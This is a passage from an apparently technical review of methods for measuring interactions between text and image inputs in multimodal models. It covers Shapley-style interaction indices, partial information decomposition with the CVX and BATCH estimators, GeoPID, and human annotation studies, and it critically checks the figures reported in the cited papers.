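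Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, check whether the highest-ranked pairs matter to the model. Their model, a feature-level version of an earlier one called I²MoE, has separate components for information unique to one modality, shared by both, or available only from the combination. From the most important 10% of text and image features, they form pairs and estimate the interaction index for the combination component, using four random contexts per pair. They then mask 5% of the pairs:

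| Pairs masked | Film genres (MM-IMDb), F1 | Hate speech (MMHS150K), accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 70.0% |
| Random | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Highest interaction index | 56.0% | 68.0% |

Kim and colleagues say that masking the highest-ranked feature pairs hurts performance more than masking random pairs on all their datasets. For hate speech, the two accuracies are nearly identical (67.98% and 67.96%), and for film genres the difference is one point, measured on a single trained model. Masking a pair also removes the separate effects of both features, so even an additive model would lose accuracy. A better test would compare the effect of masking both features with the effects of masking each one alone.

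*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses a different weighting of groups for models such as CLIP, which score the similarity between an image and a text. Each word and image patch stays visible with probability p, independently of the others. The method then fits a sum of the effects of single parts and of pairs to the model's scores by least squares. A higher p hides fewer parts, so the images stay recognisable more often.

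They tested this on composites of four pictures with a text naming the objects in them. The score measures how well an explanation links each word to the right picture, and random guessing would score 0.25. With four objects, methods that only rate single words and patches scored between 0.28 and 0.37, while their interaction method scored between 0.81 and 0.86. XCLIP, an earlier method that measures only interactions between words and patches, scored 0.92.

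Such maps can reveal interactions that happen for the wrong reason. In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a part of the picture containing the word "dollar". *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same approach to a medical version of CLIP.

### Cost and stand-ins for missing inputs

With two modalities and one fixed stand-in for each, computing the interaction term takes four model evaluations per example. For the 575 patients in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, that meant 2,300 evaluations per model, which took about three minutes. Averaging over all pairings, as EMAP does, would have taken 330,625 evaluations. The number of groups of modalities doubles with each additional modality, which is manageable for three or four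 modalities but not for hundreds of words and patches treated separately.

One version of CLIP divides a picture into 196 patches. Together with 30 pieces of text, these form 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues encode m masked images and m masked texts separately, then compare every image with every text to get m² scores. This makes the whole calculation about five times faster. Wang and Wang use random sampling, which with 128 samples takes 70 seconds per example on a laptop.

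Using one average input takes less compute than averaging the outputs, but the interaction term may then differ from the EMAP residual. Suppose the text value t and the image value v are each −1 or 1, equally often, and the score is t·v². Since v² is always 1 on the test set, the score equals t and the EMAP residual is zero. But the average image is v = 0, which never occurs in the data and gives a score of 0. The average text is also t = 0, so the interaction term for t = 1 and v = 1 is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the whole output appears to be interaction.

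The glioma study measured how much the choice of stand-in matters for a trained model. Its cross-attention model had an InterSHAP of 3.03% with average inputs, 3.51% with inputs from random patients and 12.13% with zeros. An all-zero input may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it handles real patients. The choice of stand-in changed this model's InterSHAP by 9 points, while the four fusion designs differed by less than 2.

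## Splitting information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Partial information decomposition (PID) divides the information that text and image provide about a label into four parts: redundant information, which either input provides; information unique to the text; information unique to the image; and synergistic information, which only the two together provide. It is calculated from how often each combination of text, image and label occurs and, unlike the Shapley measures, needs no stand-in for a missing input. The result describes a dataset if the labels are correct answers, or a model if they are that model's predictions.

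### Why three-way information can be negative

The usual extension of mutual information to three variables is

I(T;V;Y) = I(T;V) − I(T;V|Y) = I(T;Y) + I(V;Y) − I(T,V;Y)

The right-hand side adds what text and image each reveal about the label and subtracts what they reveal together. If the label is a fair coin flip and both inputs are copies of it, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, because the sum counts the shared bit twice. For XOR it gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 bit.

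Researchers have often used this quantity to measure redundancy, but a negative amount of redundancy makes little sense. As Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, the quantity is really redundancy minus synergy. A value of zero can mean that a dataset has neither, or that it has equal amounts of both. Let a, b and c be independent fair coin flips, and compare two datasets:

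| Dataset | Text | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | a | b | a and b |
| Mixed | a and b | a and c | a, and whether b and c differ |

In both datasets, the text alone gives 1 bit of information about the label, the image alone gives 1 bit, and together they give 2 bits, so the three-way information is zero. But in Separate, each input provides a bit that the other lacks, while Mixed has one redundant bit (a) and one synergistic bit.

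Conditional mutual information has a similar problem. Some researchers use I(T;Y|V), the information the text adds about Y once the image is known, as the text's unique information. For XOR, this approach gives 1 bit of unique information for the text and 1 bit for the image, although neither alone provides any information about Y.

### Four parts, three equations

Williams and Beer proposed PID in 2010 to separate these quantities. Write R for redundancy, U_T and U_V for the unique information of text and image, and S for synergy. The parts must satisfy

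R + U_T = I(T;Y)

R + U_V = I(V;Y)

R + U_T + U_V + S = I(T,V;Y)

Subtracting these equations from one another gives three more:

U_T + S = I(T;Y|V)

U_V + S = I(V;Y|T)

R − S = I(T;V;Y)

The conditional information thus mixes unique information with synergy, which is why it looked so large for XOR.

There are four unknowns but only three independent equations, so one part has to be defined before the others can be calculated. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables*, note that Williams and Beer's axioms do not determine the four values. Williams and Beer also proposed a specific measure, which others questioned because it can give unintuitive results.

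A definition of redundancy can satisfy the equations and still seem wrong. Suppose we define redundancy as the smaller of I(T;Y) and I(V;Y). Then no part is ever negative, but Separate has 1 bit of redundancy even though its text and image contain different coin flips. This happens because the definition depends only on how much information each input gives about Y, not on whether both give the same information.

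### Changing the pairs and keeping the labels

Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a definition in 2014 that avoids this. Its premise is that redundancy and unique information should depend only on how the text and the image each relate to the label, and that only synergy should depend on which texts appear with which images. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) applied the definition to large multimodal datasets.

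So take the real distribution p and consider every distribution q that keeps both relations:

q(t,y) = p(t,y) and q(v,y) = p(v,y)

The pairing of texts and images can vary freely within these limits. Among all such q, the definition looks for the one under which text and image together reveal the least about the label. Synergy is the information lost:

S = I_p(T,V;Y) − min_q I_q(T,V;Y)

The other parts are

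U_T = min_q I_q(T;Y|V)

U_V = min_q I_q(V;Y|T)

R = max_q I_q(T;V;Y)

The same q solves all four problems. Every allowed q has the same I(T;Y) and I(V;Y), so we can calculate the conditional and three-way information from I_q(T,V;Y) by addition and subtraction. Lowering I_q(T,V;Y) lowers both conditional terms and raises the three-way term by the same amount.

Swapping images among examples with the same label produces such a q. Hu and colleagues swapped images at random to test trained models, whereas this definition uses the swaps that most reduce the information image and text together give about the label.

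### AND and XOR by hand

For example, the label of the skunk meme is the AND of two bits. The text bit is 1 for the line about smell, and the image bit is 1 for the skunk. Suppose all four combinations are equally common.

A quarter of the memes are hateful, so the label's entropy is −0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 = 0.811 bits. Text and image together determine the label, so the total information is also 0.811 bits. If the text bit is 0, the meme is certainly harmless. If it is 1, the meme is equally likely to be hateful or harmless. Knowing the text therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so the text provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the label. The image provides the same amount.

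The hateful memes all combine the line with the skunk, so swapping their images changes nothing. Among the harmless memes, the line appears in a quarter of all memes and the skunk in another quarter. That leaves one free number, x, the share of all memes that combine the line with the skunk but have the label "harmless":

| Harmless memes | Roses | Skunk |
|---|---|---|
| Other caption | 0.25 + x | 0.25 − x |
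| Line about smell | 0.25 − x | x |

No share can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 0.25. In the real data it is 0.

Only the combination of line and skunk leaves any doubt about the label. It makes up 0.25 + x of the data, and a fraction 0.25/(0.25 + x) of it is hateful. The total information is therefore

I_q(T,V;Y) = 0.811 − (0.25 + x) · h(0.25/(0.25 + x))

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability p.

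| x | Information from both inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 (the real pairs) | 0.811 bits |
| 1/12 (random swaps within each label) | 0.541 bits |
| 1/8 | 0.467 bits |
| 1/4 | 0.311 bits |

The information keeps falling until x = 0.25. At that point the line always appears with the skunk and the other caption always appears with roses, so someone who has read the caption learns nothing more from the picture. Half of the skunk memes are hateful and half are harmless.

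Synergy is thus 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits. Each input's unique information is 0.311 − 0.311 = 0, and redundancy is 0.311 bits. OR has the same values.

For XOR, each input alone is independent of the label. We can therefore choose a q in which text, image and label are all independent of one another, which reduces the information the inputs give about the label from 1 bit to 0. So the entire bit is synergy, and none of it is redundant or unique information.

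### Synergy without a non-additive interaction

AND gets more than 60% of its information from synergy, yet an additive model with a cut-off computes it perfectly. Synergy's share can be even larger for a label that an additive model predicts without error. Suppose the text provides one number and the image another, both drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, and the label is whether their sum is positive. Each number alone provides 0.28 bits about the label, and the two together provide 1 bit. Because both numbers relate to the label in the same way, we can re-pair them so that they are always equal. The second number then adds nothing to the first, so the pair provides only 0.28 bits. Redundancy is therefore 0.28 bits and synergy 0.72 bits.

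So high synergy shows that a task requires combining the inputs, but the combination may be a simple sum. The apple-counting task is also almost entirely synergy. Detecting interactions in the sense of Hessel and Lee requires a further test, such as EMAP.

### CVX, for data with few categories

The calculation for AND had one free number. A dataset with 20 kinds of text, 20 kinds of image and two labels has 800 probabilities to choose, so Liang and colleagues solve the problem numerically. Their estimator CVX (short for convex) works as follows:

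1. Sort the texts into a small number of groups, and the images likewise. For simple numerical inputs, the groups are the bins of a histogram. For real datasets, Liang and colleagues compress the features and form 20 clusters per modality.
2. Count how often each text group, image group and label occur together. This gives a three-dimensional table of probabilities, p(t,v,y).
3. Search for another table, q, with no negative entries. Adding up its entries over the images must give p(t,y), and adding them up over the texts must give p(v,y).
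4. Among these tables, choose the one that leaves the most uncertainty about the label, H_q(Y|T,V).
5. Insert the result into the definitions of R, U_T, U_V and S.

Earlier attempts with general-purpose solvers had run into numerical trouble at the fourth step. Liang and colleagues rewrote the uncertainty as

H_q(Y|T,V) = log|Y| − KL(q‖q̃), with q̃(t,v,y) = q(t,v)/|Y|

where |Y| is the number of labels and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The distribution q̃ keeps the text-image pairs of q but makes every label equally likely. The best q is the one closest to its own q̃. (The paper prints "maximise" in front of the divergence where it should have "minimise".) This divergence is convex, so standard software can find the global minimum, provided that each variable has no more than about 100 categories.

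CVX's main weakness is its dependence on the clusters. If a cluster contains both skunks and roses, CVX cannot recover the insult. If the clusters are so fine that each combination of text cluster and image cluster occurs only once, the pair seems to determine the label exactly, and even random labels appear to contain synergy.

### BATCH, for continuous features

Liang and colleagues built a separate estimator, BATCH, for inputs such as embeddings, where hardly any value occurs twice. It replaces the table over all possible inputs with a table over a random batch of examples:

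1. Train a classifier that predicts the label from the text alone, another that uses the image alone, and a third that uses both. Freeze all three.
2. Draw a batch of 256 examples. A small neural network assigns a positive weight to every text with every image and every label. With two labels, this makes 131,072 weights.
3. Rescale the weights so that they respect both relations to the label. For each text, the weights for "yes" must add up to the share that the text classifier predicts, and for each image to the share that the image classifier predicts. Correcting the rows upsets the columns and vice versa, so the program alternates between them. This is Sinkhorn's algorithm.
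4. Calculate how much information text and image provide about the label in this table. Adjust the network to reduce it.
5. Repeat with new batches, then calculate the four parts.

All the steps of Sinkhorn's algorithm are differentiable, so the network can learn from the rescaled table. The final calculation needs four amounts of information. The single-input classifiers supply I(T;Y) and I(V;Y), the classifier with both inputs supplies I_p(T,V;Y), and the learned table supplies I_q(T,V;Y). Then

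S = I_p(T,V;Y) − I_q(T,V;Y)

U_T = I_q(T,V;Y) − I(V;Y)

U_V = I_q(T,V;Y) − I(T;Y)

and redundancy is I(T;Y) + I(V;Y) − I_q(T,V;Y). The paper's appendix sets redundancy equal to I_q(T,V;Y) itself, which would contradict the consistency equations whenever there is unique information.

The network can only re-pair texts and images within the same batch, so it may miss the pairing that loses the most information. Liang and colleagues use large batches to limit this problem.

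### Tests on artificial data

Both estimators reproduce the exact values for AND, OR and XOR to two decimals. Liang and colleagues then generated harder data from hidden features, some of which went into both inputs and some into only one. They chose which features determined the label, and so which part should dominate:

| Features that determine the label | Source of the values | R | U_1 | U_2 | S |
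|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both inputs | Stated truth | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | CVX | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| | BATCH | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Only in input 1 | Stated truth | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| | CVX | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.05 |
| | BATCH | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Some from each input | Stated truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| | CVX | 0.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | BATCH | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

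The estimators identify the largest part correctly in each case, but their amounts are far below the stated true values. The gap may come more from the stated values than from the estimators, because Liang and colleagues calculated those values from their best model's accuracy with a formula that gives an upper limit. For example, 75% accuracy on two equally common labels allows at most 0.585 bits of information, but a model that is 75% sure of every answer has only 0.19 bits.

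The estimated split for the last dataset is also less wrong than it looks. The label depends on whether an average of transformed features is above zero. If the features of the two inputs contribute to that average separately, the dataset matches the example with the sum of two numbers, where 28% of the information is redundant. CVX estimates 32% redundancy and BATCH 37%. The stated ground truth is 100% synergy because the label uses features from both inputs, but Bertschinger and colleagues define synergy differently.

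The 0.05 bits of synergy that CVX estimates in the other two datasets are harder to defend. Liang and colleagues warn that such false synergy matters most when there is little information overall. They also write that BATCH generally gives higher synergy estimates than CVX, but it does so in only one of their ten artificial datasets. The two estimates can also differ widely on real data. For VQA 2.0, CVX gives 4.92 bits of synergy and BATCH gives 0.16.

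### The same points in different coordinates

In another test, Liang and colleagues drew a million points from two round clouds centred on opposite sides of the origin. Each point's label is the cloud it came from, and its two coordinates are the two inputs. They sorted each coordinate into 50 bins and applied CVX.

With ordinary x and y coordinates, the split depends on where the clouds lie. If one cloud is to the left of the origin and the other to the right, almost all the information is unique to x. If they lie on a diagonal, x and y are equally informative, and redundancy and synergy reach their maximum. In both cases the best classifier is a straight line, which is an additive model, so the synergy on the diagonal again does not require a non-additive interaction.

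Liang and colleagues then described the same points in polar coordinates, using the direction θ of the line through the point and the origin, from 0° to 180°, and the position r along that line, which can be negative. Redundancy is now zero, and θ has no unique information because every line crosses both clouds in the same way. With one cloud above the origin and the other below, nearly all the information is unique to r. In the more common polar coordinates, where the angle covers the full circle and r is never negative, nearly all of it is unique to the angle. The total information is the same in all these versions.

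The four parts change because polar coordinates mix x and y, so the two inputs are no longer the same. This doesn't make the decomposition arbitrary for a dataset of images and texts, where it is clear which input is which. Re-encoding the images separately from the texts, without losing information, changes none of the parts because the definition uses only probabilities. The parts can change when the encoding loses information, as clusters and embeddings usually do. Even in this simple test, the bins lost about 6% of the information when the label was the output of the best linear classifier.

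### Disagreement about redundancy

In AND, the text and image bits are independent, yet they have 0.311 bits of redundancy. Some researchers consider this undesirable, since independent inputs seem to have nothing to share. One defence of the result is that you can tell the meme is harmless from a caption without the line about smell, or from a picture without the skunk. When both are missing, either input alone gives the answer.

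Pica and colleagues respond by dividing redundancy into a part that comes from correlations between the inputs and a part that does not. All of AND's redundancy is of the second kind. They prove that this kind never occurs without synergy, and AND does contain synergy. They separate the two parts by comparing three decompositions of the same data, with the text, the image and the label each serving once as the variable to predict.

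Pica and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues for two inputs was widely accepted and that nobody had yet questioned it, but that there was no consensus on how to handle more than two inputs. The number of parts grows from 4 with two inputs to 18 with three and 166 with four.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by decomposing each pair of modalities separately, but this can miss all the information the modalities carry about the label. Suppose a video, its sound and its transcript each contain one independent random bit, and the label is 1 when the number of ones is odd. Any two of them give no information about the label, so every term in all three decompositions is zero, even though the three inputs together determine the label. This difficulty doesn't arise with one image and one text.

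### Errors from the classifiers

BATCH uses a classifier's estimate of the relation between an input and the label, rather than the true relation. Liang and colleagues note that if the classifier with both inputs is too weak, BATCH underestimates the total information and therefore the synergy, but the other parts do not change. They recommend trying more powerful models until the estimated synergy stops rising.

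Errors in the single-input classifiers can matter more because their estimates affect all four parts. Suppose the label is a bit in the text and the image is irrelevant. The correct result is 1 bit of unique text information. But if the text classifier fails to learn and gives both labels a probability of 50%, while the multimodal classifier succeeds, BATCH finds a table in which the inputs carry no information about the label and reports 1 bit of synergy. Researchers who put more effort into the multimodal classifier than into the others could therefore find synergy that isn't there.

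The two single-input classifiers can also make incompatible predictions. If one predicts "yes" for 60% of the batch on average and the other for 50%, no table can match both, so Sinkhorn's algorithm has no exact solution.

### Decomposing single examples

A dataset's totals can hide large differences between examples. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* that one input may be enough for some examples while others need both. LSMI, an estimator from 2025, calculates the parts for each example separately. Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026) build on LSMI in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*.

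The information that a particular text t provides about a particular label y is i(t;y) = log₂[p(y|t)/p(y)]. It is negative when the text makes the correct label less likely. Ryan and colleagues write it as a difference between two terms:

i(t;y) = i⁺(t) − i⁻(t;y), with i⁺(t) = −log₂ p(t) and i⁻(t;y) = −log₂ p(t|y)

A rare text has a large i⁺ and could potentially reveal a lot. The term i⁻ is how surprising the text remains once the label is known. The redundancy of an example is the smaller i⁺ of the two inputs minus the smaller i⁻:

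r = min(i⁺(t), i⁺(v)) − min(i⁻(t;y), i⁻(v;y))

The unique parts are u_T = i(t;y) − r and u_V = i(v;y) − r, and synergy is the rest of the total. Ryan and colleagues estimate these quantities by training three classifiers, as in BATCH, plus models of how common each embedding is. This method requires no search over pairings.

For the four skunk memes, the formulas give:

| Meme | r | u_T | u_V | s |
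|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other caption, roses | 0.415 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other caption, skunk | 0.415 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Line about smell, roses | 0.415 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Line about smell, skunk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.561 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The negative values make sense because a skunk makes an insult more likely, so it is misleading when the meme is harmless, and the caption has to correct for this. But the averages differ from those under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, which is based on pairings and gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. For the dataset Separate, the formulas for single examples give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, while the definition based on pairings gives 2 bits of unique information. Results from LSMI and BATCH are therefore not comparable, even if both estimators work perfectly.

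With continuous embeddings, r also depends on the scale of each embedding, because it is calculated from densities instead of probabilities. Doubling every number in the image embedding adds 1 bit per dimension to both i⁺ and i⁻ of the image, but doesn't change how much information the image provides about the label. If both terms become larger than those of the text, the formula for r uses only the text's terms, and redundancy equals all the information the text provides about the label. Shrinking the image embedding enough makes redundancy equal all the information the image provides. The embeddings therefore need comparable scales for r to be meaningful.

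Ryan and colleagues checked their estimates by adding image captions to the text of the Hateful Memes dataset. This copies information from the image into the text, so redundancy should rise and the image's unique information should fall. In the training data, redundancy rose by 319.3% and unique image information fell by 50.6%. Both changes are in the expected direction, but their correct sizes are unknown.

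Yang and colleagues instead build the decomposition into a model. For each input, the model separates features that predict the label by themselves from features that do not. It divides the predictive features into shared and unique ones, and combines the remaining features of both inputs into a synergy component. Another small network then sets each component's weight for each example. The model doesn't measure the parts in bits, and its way of separating features doesn't suit every task. In AND, for example, the text bit is informative by itself and also necessary for the synergy, so it belongs in both groups.

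### GeoPID and the geometry of hidden layers

The estimators so far train extra networks or search for the worst pairing. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPID*, published in October, instead read the parts from the hidden layers of a vision-language model. Such a model represents each piece of the image and each word as a long list of numbers, which one can think of as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. GeoPID compares the directions that image and text occupy:

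1. Find the 64 main directions of the image arrows at a given layer, and the 64 main directions of the text arrows.
2. Match the two sets as closely as possible and measure the angles between them. Directions less than about 46° apart count as shared.
3. Remove the text's directions from the image arrows and keep up to 32 main directions of what is left. These are unique to the image. Do the same for the text.
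4. Find the 128 main directions of image and text combined. Everything outside them is the space in which to look for synergy.
5. Take the arrow for the last piece of the input, from which the model produces its answer. Project it onto each group of directions and measure how closely the result is related to the correct answer.

Kim and colleagues describe this as reading information from the "rank" of the representations, the number of independent directions they occupy. The rank only limits the size of the groups, though. The reported values come from a quantity called matrix-based Rényi-2 mutual information. Their formula for it simplifies to

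I₂ = log(average squared cosine for pairs with the same answer / average squared cosine for all pairs)

where the cosine says how similar the projected arrows of two examples are. If examples with the same answer resemble each other more than examples in general do, I₂ is positive.

For synergy, Kim and colleagues subtract the value they get after giving each text the wrong image:

S = I₂(correct pairs) − average I₂(mismatched pairs)

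In one test, replacing each image with another from the same category of question reduced I₂ in the synergy space from 0.415 to 0.032. The researchers interpret this as evidence that S depends on the match between image and text. But I₂ would also fall if the model ignored the text and read the answer from the image, because the wrong image would contain the wrong answer. The perceptual score has the same weakness, so S may include unique image information.

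The four values also do not add up to a total. On MMBench, I₂ for the whole arrow averages 0.048, while synergy alone is 0.300. Unlike ordinary mutual information, I₂ can increase when one discards part of the data. The averages in the formula include each example paired with itself, so if all the arrows were at right angles to one another, each example would resemble only itself and I₂ would reach its maximum, even if the arrows were random. Synergy can also be slightly negative, which the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues rules out.

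The values also depend on the number of directions kept. Raising the limit for unique image directions from 16 to 512 more than tripled the average unique image information, from 0.0146 to 0.0479, but did not change the ranking of the six models Kim and colleagues tested. GeoPID is therefore better suited to comparing models or layers under the same settings than to estimating what share of a model's information is synergy.

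## Synergy in datasets, in smaller fusion models and in human judgement

Liang and colleagues applied their two estimators, CVX and BATCH, to eight real datasets. Two of these are for visual question answering. For the other six, the estimates in bits are:

| Dataset | Task | Redundancy | Unique to input 1 | Unique to input 2 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST | Digits, from pictures and sound | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
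| ENRICO | Types of user-interface design | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| MIMIC | Predictions for intensive-care patients | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.01 |
| MOSEI | Sentiment in opinion videos | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| UR-FUNNY | Humour in TED talks | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| MUSTARD | Sarcasm in television comedies | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The last three datasets have text, video and audio, and their values are averages over the three possible pairs.

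Redundancy is the largest component only for ENRICO. A single input provides most of the information in AV-MNIST, MIMIC and MOSEI, while synergy is the largest component in the humour and sarcasm datasets. In MUSTARD, synergy is higher between text and audio (0.37 bits) or text and video (0.34) than between video and audio (0.20). That makes sense if sarcasm often comes from a tone or facial expression that contradicts the words.

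Liang and colleagues describe language as the dominant input in MOSEI, but their detailed figures imply that video provides 1.00 bit about the label, text 0.30 and audio 0.26. The text and video figures are probably swapped, since an additive model they trained on MOSEI reached 80% with text plus either other input, but only 65% with video and audio.

### Impossible totals for question answering

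CVX gives much larger values for the question-answering datasets. Synergy makes up 4.92 of 6.58 bits (75%) for VQA 2.0 and 5.16 of 6.19 bits (83%) for CLEVR, a dataset of automatically generated questions about computer-rendered scenes. However, Liang and colleagues write that they kept only the questions answered "yes" or "no". A yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so neither total is possible for the data they describe.

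BATCH gives totals of 0.49 bits for VQA 2.0 and 0.06 for CLEVR. The CLEVR figure must be far too low, because the picture and the question together determine every answer. BATCH relies on small classifiers, which apparently learned almost nothing about CLEVR. Synergy is the largest part for both datasets with either estimator, but its share is lower with BATCH, at 33% for VQA 2.0 and 50% for CLEVR. We can't rely on either estimator for the amount.

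### What human annotators agreed on

Nobody knows the true values for real datasets, so the researchers compared their estimates with human judgement. In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, Liang and colleagues tested three annotation schemes on 50 examples from each of five datasets:

- Partial labels: one person guesses the label from the first modality, another from the second, and another sees both.
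- Counterfactual labels: one person guesses the label from a single modality, then sees the other and decides whether to change the answer.
- Direct ratings: people see both modalities and the correct label, then rate redundancy, each modality's unique information and synergy from 0 to 5.

Three annotators gave partial labels, six gave counterfactual labels and three gave direct ratings, which makes twelve in total. The appendix lists the same groups but gives the total as 18. All the annotators knew about machine learning.

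The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between annotators. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For labels based on both modalities, alpha was about 0.7. For the direct ratings, it was 0.43 for redundancy, 0.47 and 0.54 for unique information, and 0.49 for synergy. The paper with the estimators reports 0.68 to 0.72 for ratings on the same scale. That paper gives the number of examples per dataset as 50 in one place and 10 in another, so the two sets of figures may come from different samples.

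Within individual datasets, agreement on synergy was no better than chance: −0.04 for VQA 2.0, −0.07 for MOSEI, −0.03 for UR-FUNNY and −0.04 for MUSTARD. The overall agreement therefore probably comes from differences between datasets. Annotators agreed that question answering requires more synergy than judging videos, but they often disagreed about whether the humour or sarcasm in a video was already in the words or appeared only with the picture.

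One annotator consistently gave VQA 2.0 high ratings for unique image information, while the other two chose synergy. Either view is defensible, since the image contains the answer and the question determines which part of the image matters. But the published averages are 0 for unique information and 4.97 for synergy, which doesn't fit with one of three annotators consistently rating unique image information highly.

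Liang and colleagues also converted the guesses into information by treating the two single-modality guesses as the inputs and the answer based on both modalities as the label. The shares of synergy, with video and text as the inputs for the last three datasets, are:

| Dataset | Direct ratings | Converted partial labels | BATCH | CVX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 100% | 65% | 33% | 75% |
| CLEVR | 100% | 74% | 50% | 83% |
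| MUSTARD | 28% | 39% | 67% | not reported |
| UR-FUNNY | 26% | 31% | 52% | not reported |
| MOSEI | 18% | 23% | 0% | not reported |

Ratings, partial labels and BATCH all show more synergy in sarcasm than in humour, and more in humour than in sentiment. But people see much more synergy in question answering than in sarcasm, while BATCH estimates a larger share for sarcasm than for either question-answering dataset. The counterfactual labels give humour a smaller synergy share (17%) than sentiment (22%).

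Converting guesses can also miss synergy entirely. Suppose annotators see only the caption or only the picture of each skunk meme and always guess "harmless", because neither is offensive alone. Their guesses never vary, so they contain no information about the label, and the conversion gives zero synergy instead of the correct 0.5 bits.

### What a human rating can validate

Human ratings can show whether an estimator ranks datasets plausibly, but they cannot confirm an amount in bits, because a rating from 0 to 5 is not measured in bits. Liang and colleagues rescaled each dataset's ratings to add up to the estimated total. For VQA 2.0, this gave 6.58 bits of synergy, which repeats the impossible total from CVX.

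They report that people and estimators agree on the largest part for four of six datasets (AV-MNIST, VQA 2.0, CLEVR and MOSEI). But on MOSEI, the people's highest value is redundancy (0.32 after rescaling) and the estimator's is unique information (0.49), so only the other three match.

The ratings also do not show that a task requires a non-additive interaction. Annotators rate how much the two modalities together allow a prediction that neither allows alone. The apple-counting task would get the top rating, even though an additive model solves it. The ratings are also based on how people solve a task, and a model may find a shortcut that people overlook.

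### Which fusion designs captured synergy

To measure trained models, Liang and colleagues replaced the correct labels with each model's predictions and decomposed the information that the inputs provide about those. They tested ten designs on their artificial datasets. On the one whose label depends on separate features of both inputs, the results were:

| Design | Synergy in predictions | Accuracy |
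|---|---|---|
| Training to reconstruct the inputs as well | 0.34 bits | 74% |
| Products of features plus single-input terms | 0.32 bits | 74% |
| Tensor fusion (all products of features) | 0.31 bits | 73% |
| Early fusion (joining the inputs at the start) | 0.29 bits | 72% |
| Multimodal transformer | 0.29 bits | 72% |
| Products of matching features only | 0.14 bits | 66% |
| Additive (average of two models) | 0.13 bits | 56% |
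| Learned multiplicative weights | 0.12 bits | 65% |
| Additive, rewarded for agreement | 0.09 bits | 66% |
| Rewarded for aligned features | 0.08 bits | 63% |

These values come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary table lists the values for seven of the ten designs under the wrong headings. For example, early fusion's 0.29 bits appear under alignment.

Fusion models designed to capture synergy did not reliably capture more of it. Two of these designs, one that multiplies matching features and one that learns multiplicative weights, captured less than half as much as early fusion, which only joins the inputs.

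The additive designs evidently had training problems unrelated to synergy, so their low scores don't show that addition was the obstacle. On another artificial dataset, the label depends only on the first input, so an additive model needs only to ignore the second. Guessing gives about 50% on this dataset, and early fusion reached 73%, the additive model 61%, and the version rewarded for agreement 38%.

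### Does a match between model and data predict accuracy?

Liang and colleagues then tested whether a model is more accurate when it captures the kinds of information its dataset contains. To calculate an agreement score, they multiplied each kind's share of the dataset's information by the number of bits of that kind in the model's predictions, then added the four products.

For the dataset in the table above, CVX estimates 64% synergy, 32% redundancy and 5% information unique to the second input. The reconstruction model has 0.34 bits of synergy, 0.14 bits of redundancy and no information unique to the second input, so its score is 0.64 × 0.34 + 0.32 × 0.14 = 0.26. Its accuracy is 74%. The alignment model scores 0.07 and has an accuracy of 63%. The additive model scores 0.14, twice the alignment model's score, but its accuracy is only 56%.

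Across the ten artificial datasets, the correlation between this score and accuracy was 0.81. Some of this correlation may reflect how well the models had learned in general, because the score uses amounts in bits for the model but shares for the dataset. A model with a low total therefore gets a low score whatever its mix of information.

Liang and colleagues also used the decomposition to choose models for new data. For each new dataset, they found the artificial dataset with the most similar mix of interactions and recommended the three models that worked best on it. On six real datasets, the recommendations reached 95% to 100% of the best model's accuracy, but they do not compare this with choosing at random. On MIMIC, every listed model scored 91% or 92%, so even the worst choice would have reached about 99% of the best. ENRICO is a harder test because accuracy ranged from 30% to 56%,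 and the method found the best model there.

The estimates also fit earlier results for two cancers, in which researchers predicted survival from tissue images and genetic data. For lower-grade glioma, synergy was 0.02 bits, and using both inputs raised the chance of ranking two patients correctly from 79.2% to 80.8%. For pancreatic cancer, synergy was 0.15 bits, and the chance rose from 59.3% to 65.3%. The pancreatic estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 209 patients, sorted into nine combinations of clusters and four survival classes. By a standard approximation, such a table would show about 0.08 bits of total information even if the inputs were unrelated to survival.

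### Synergy in the labels and in the predictions

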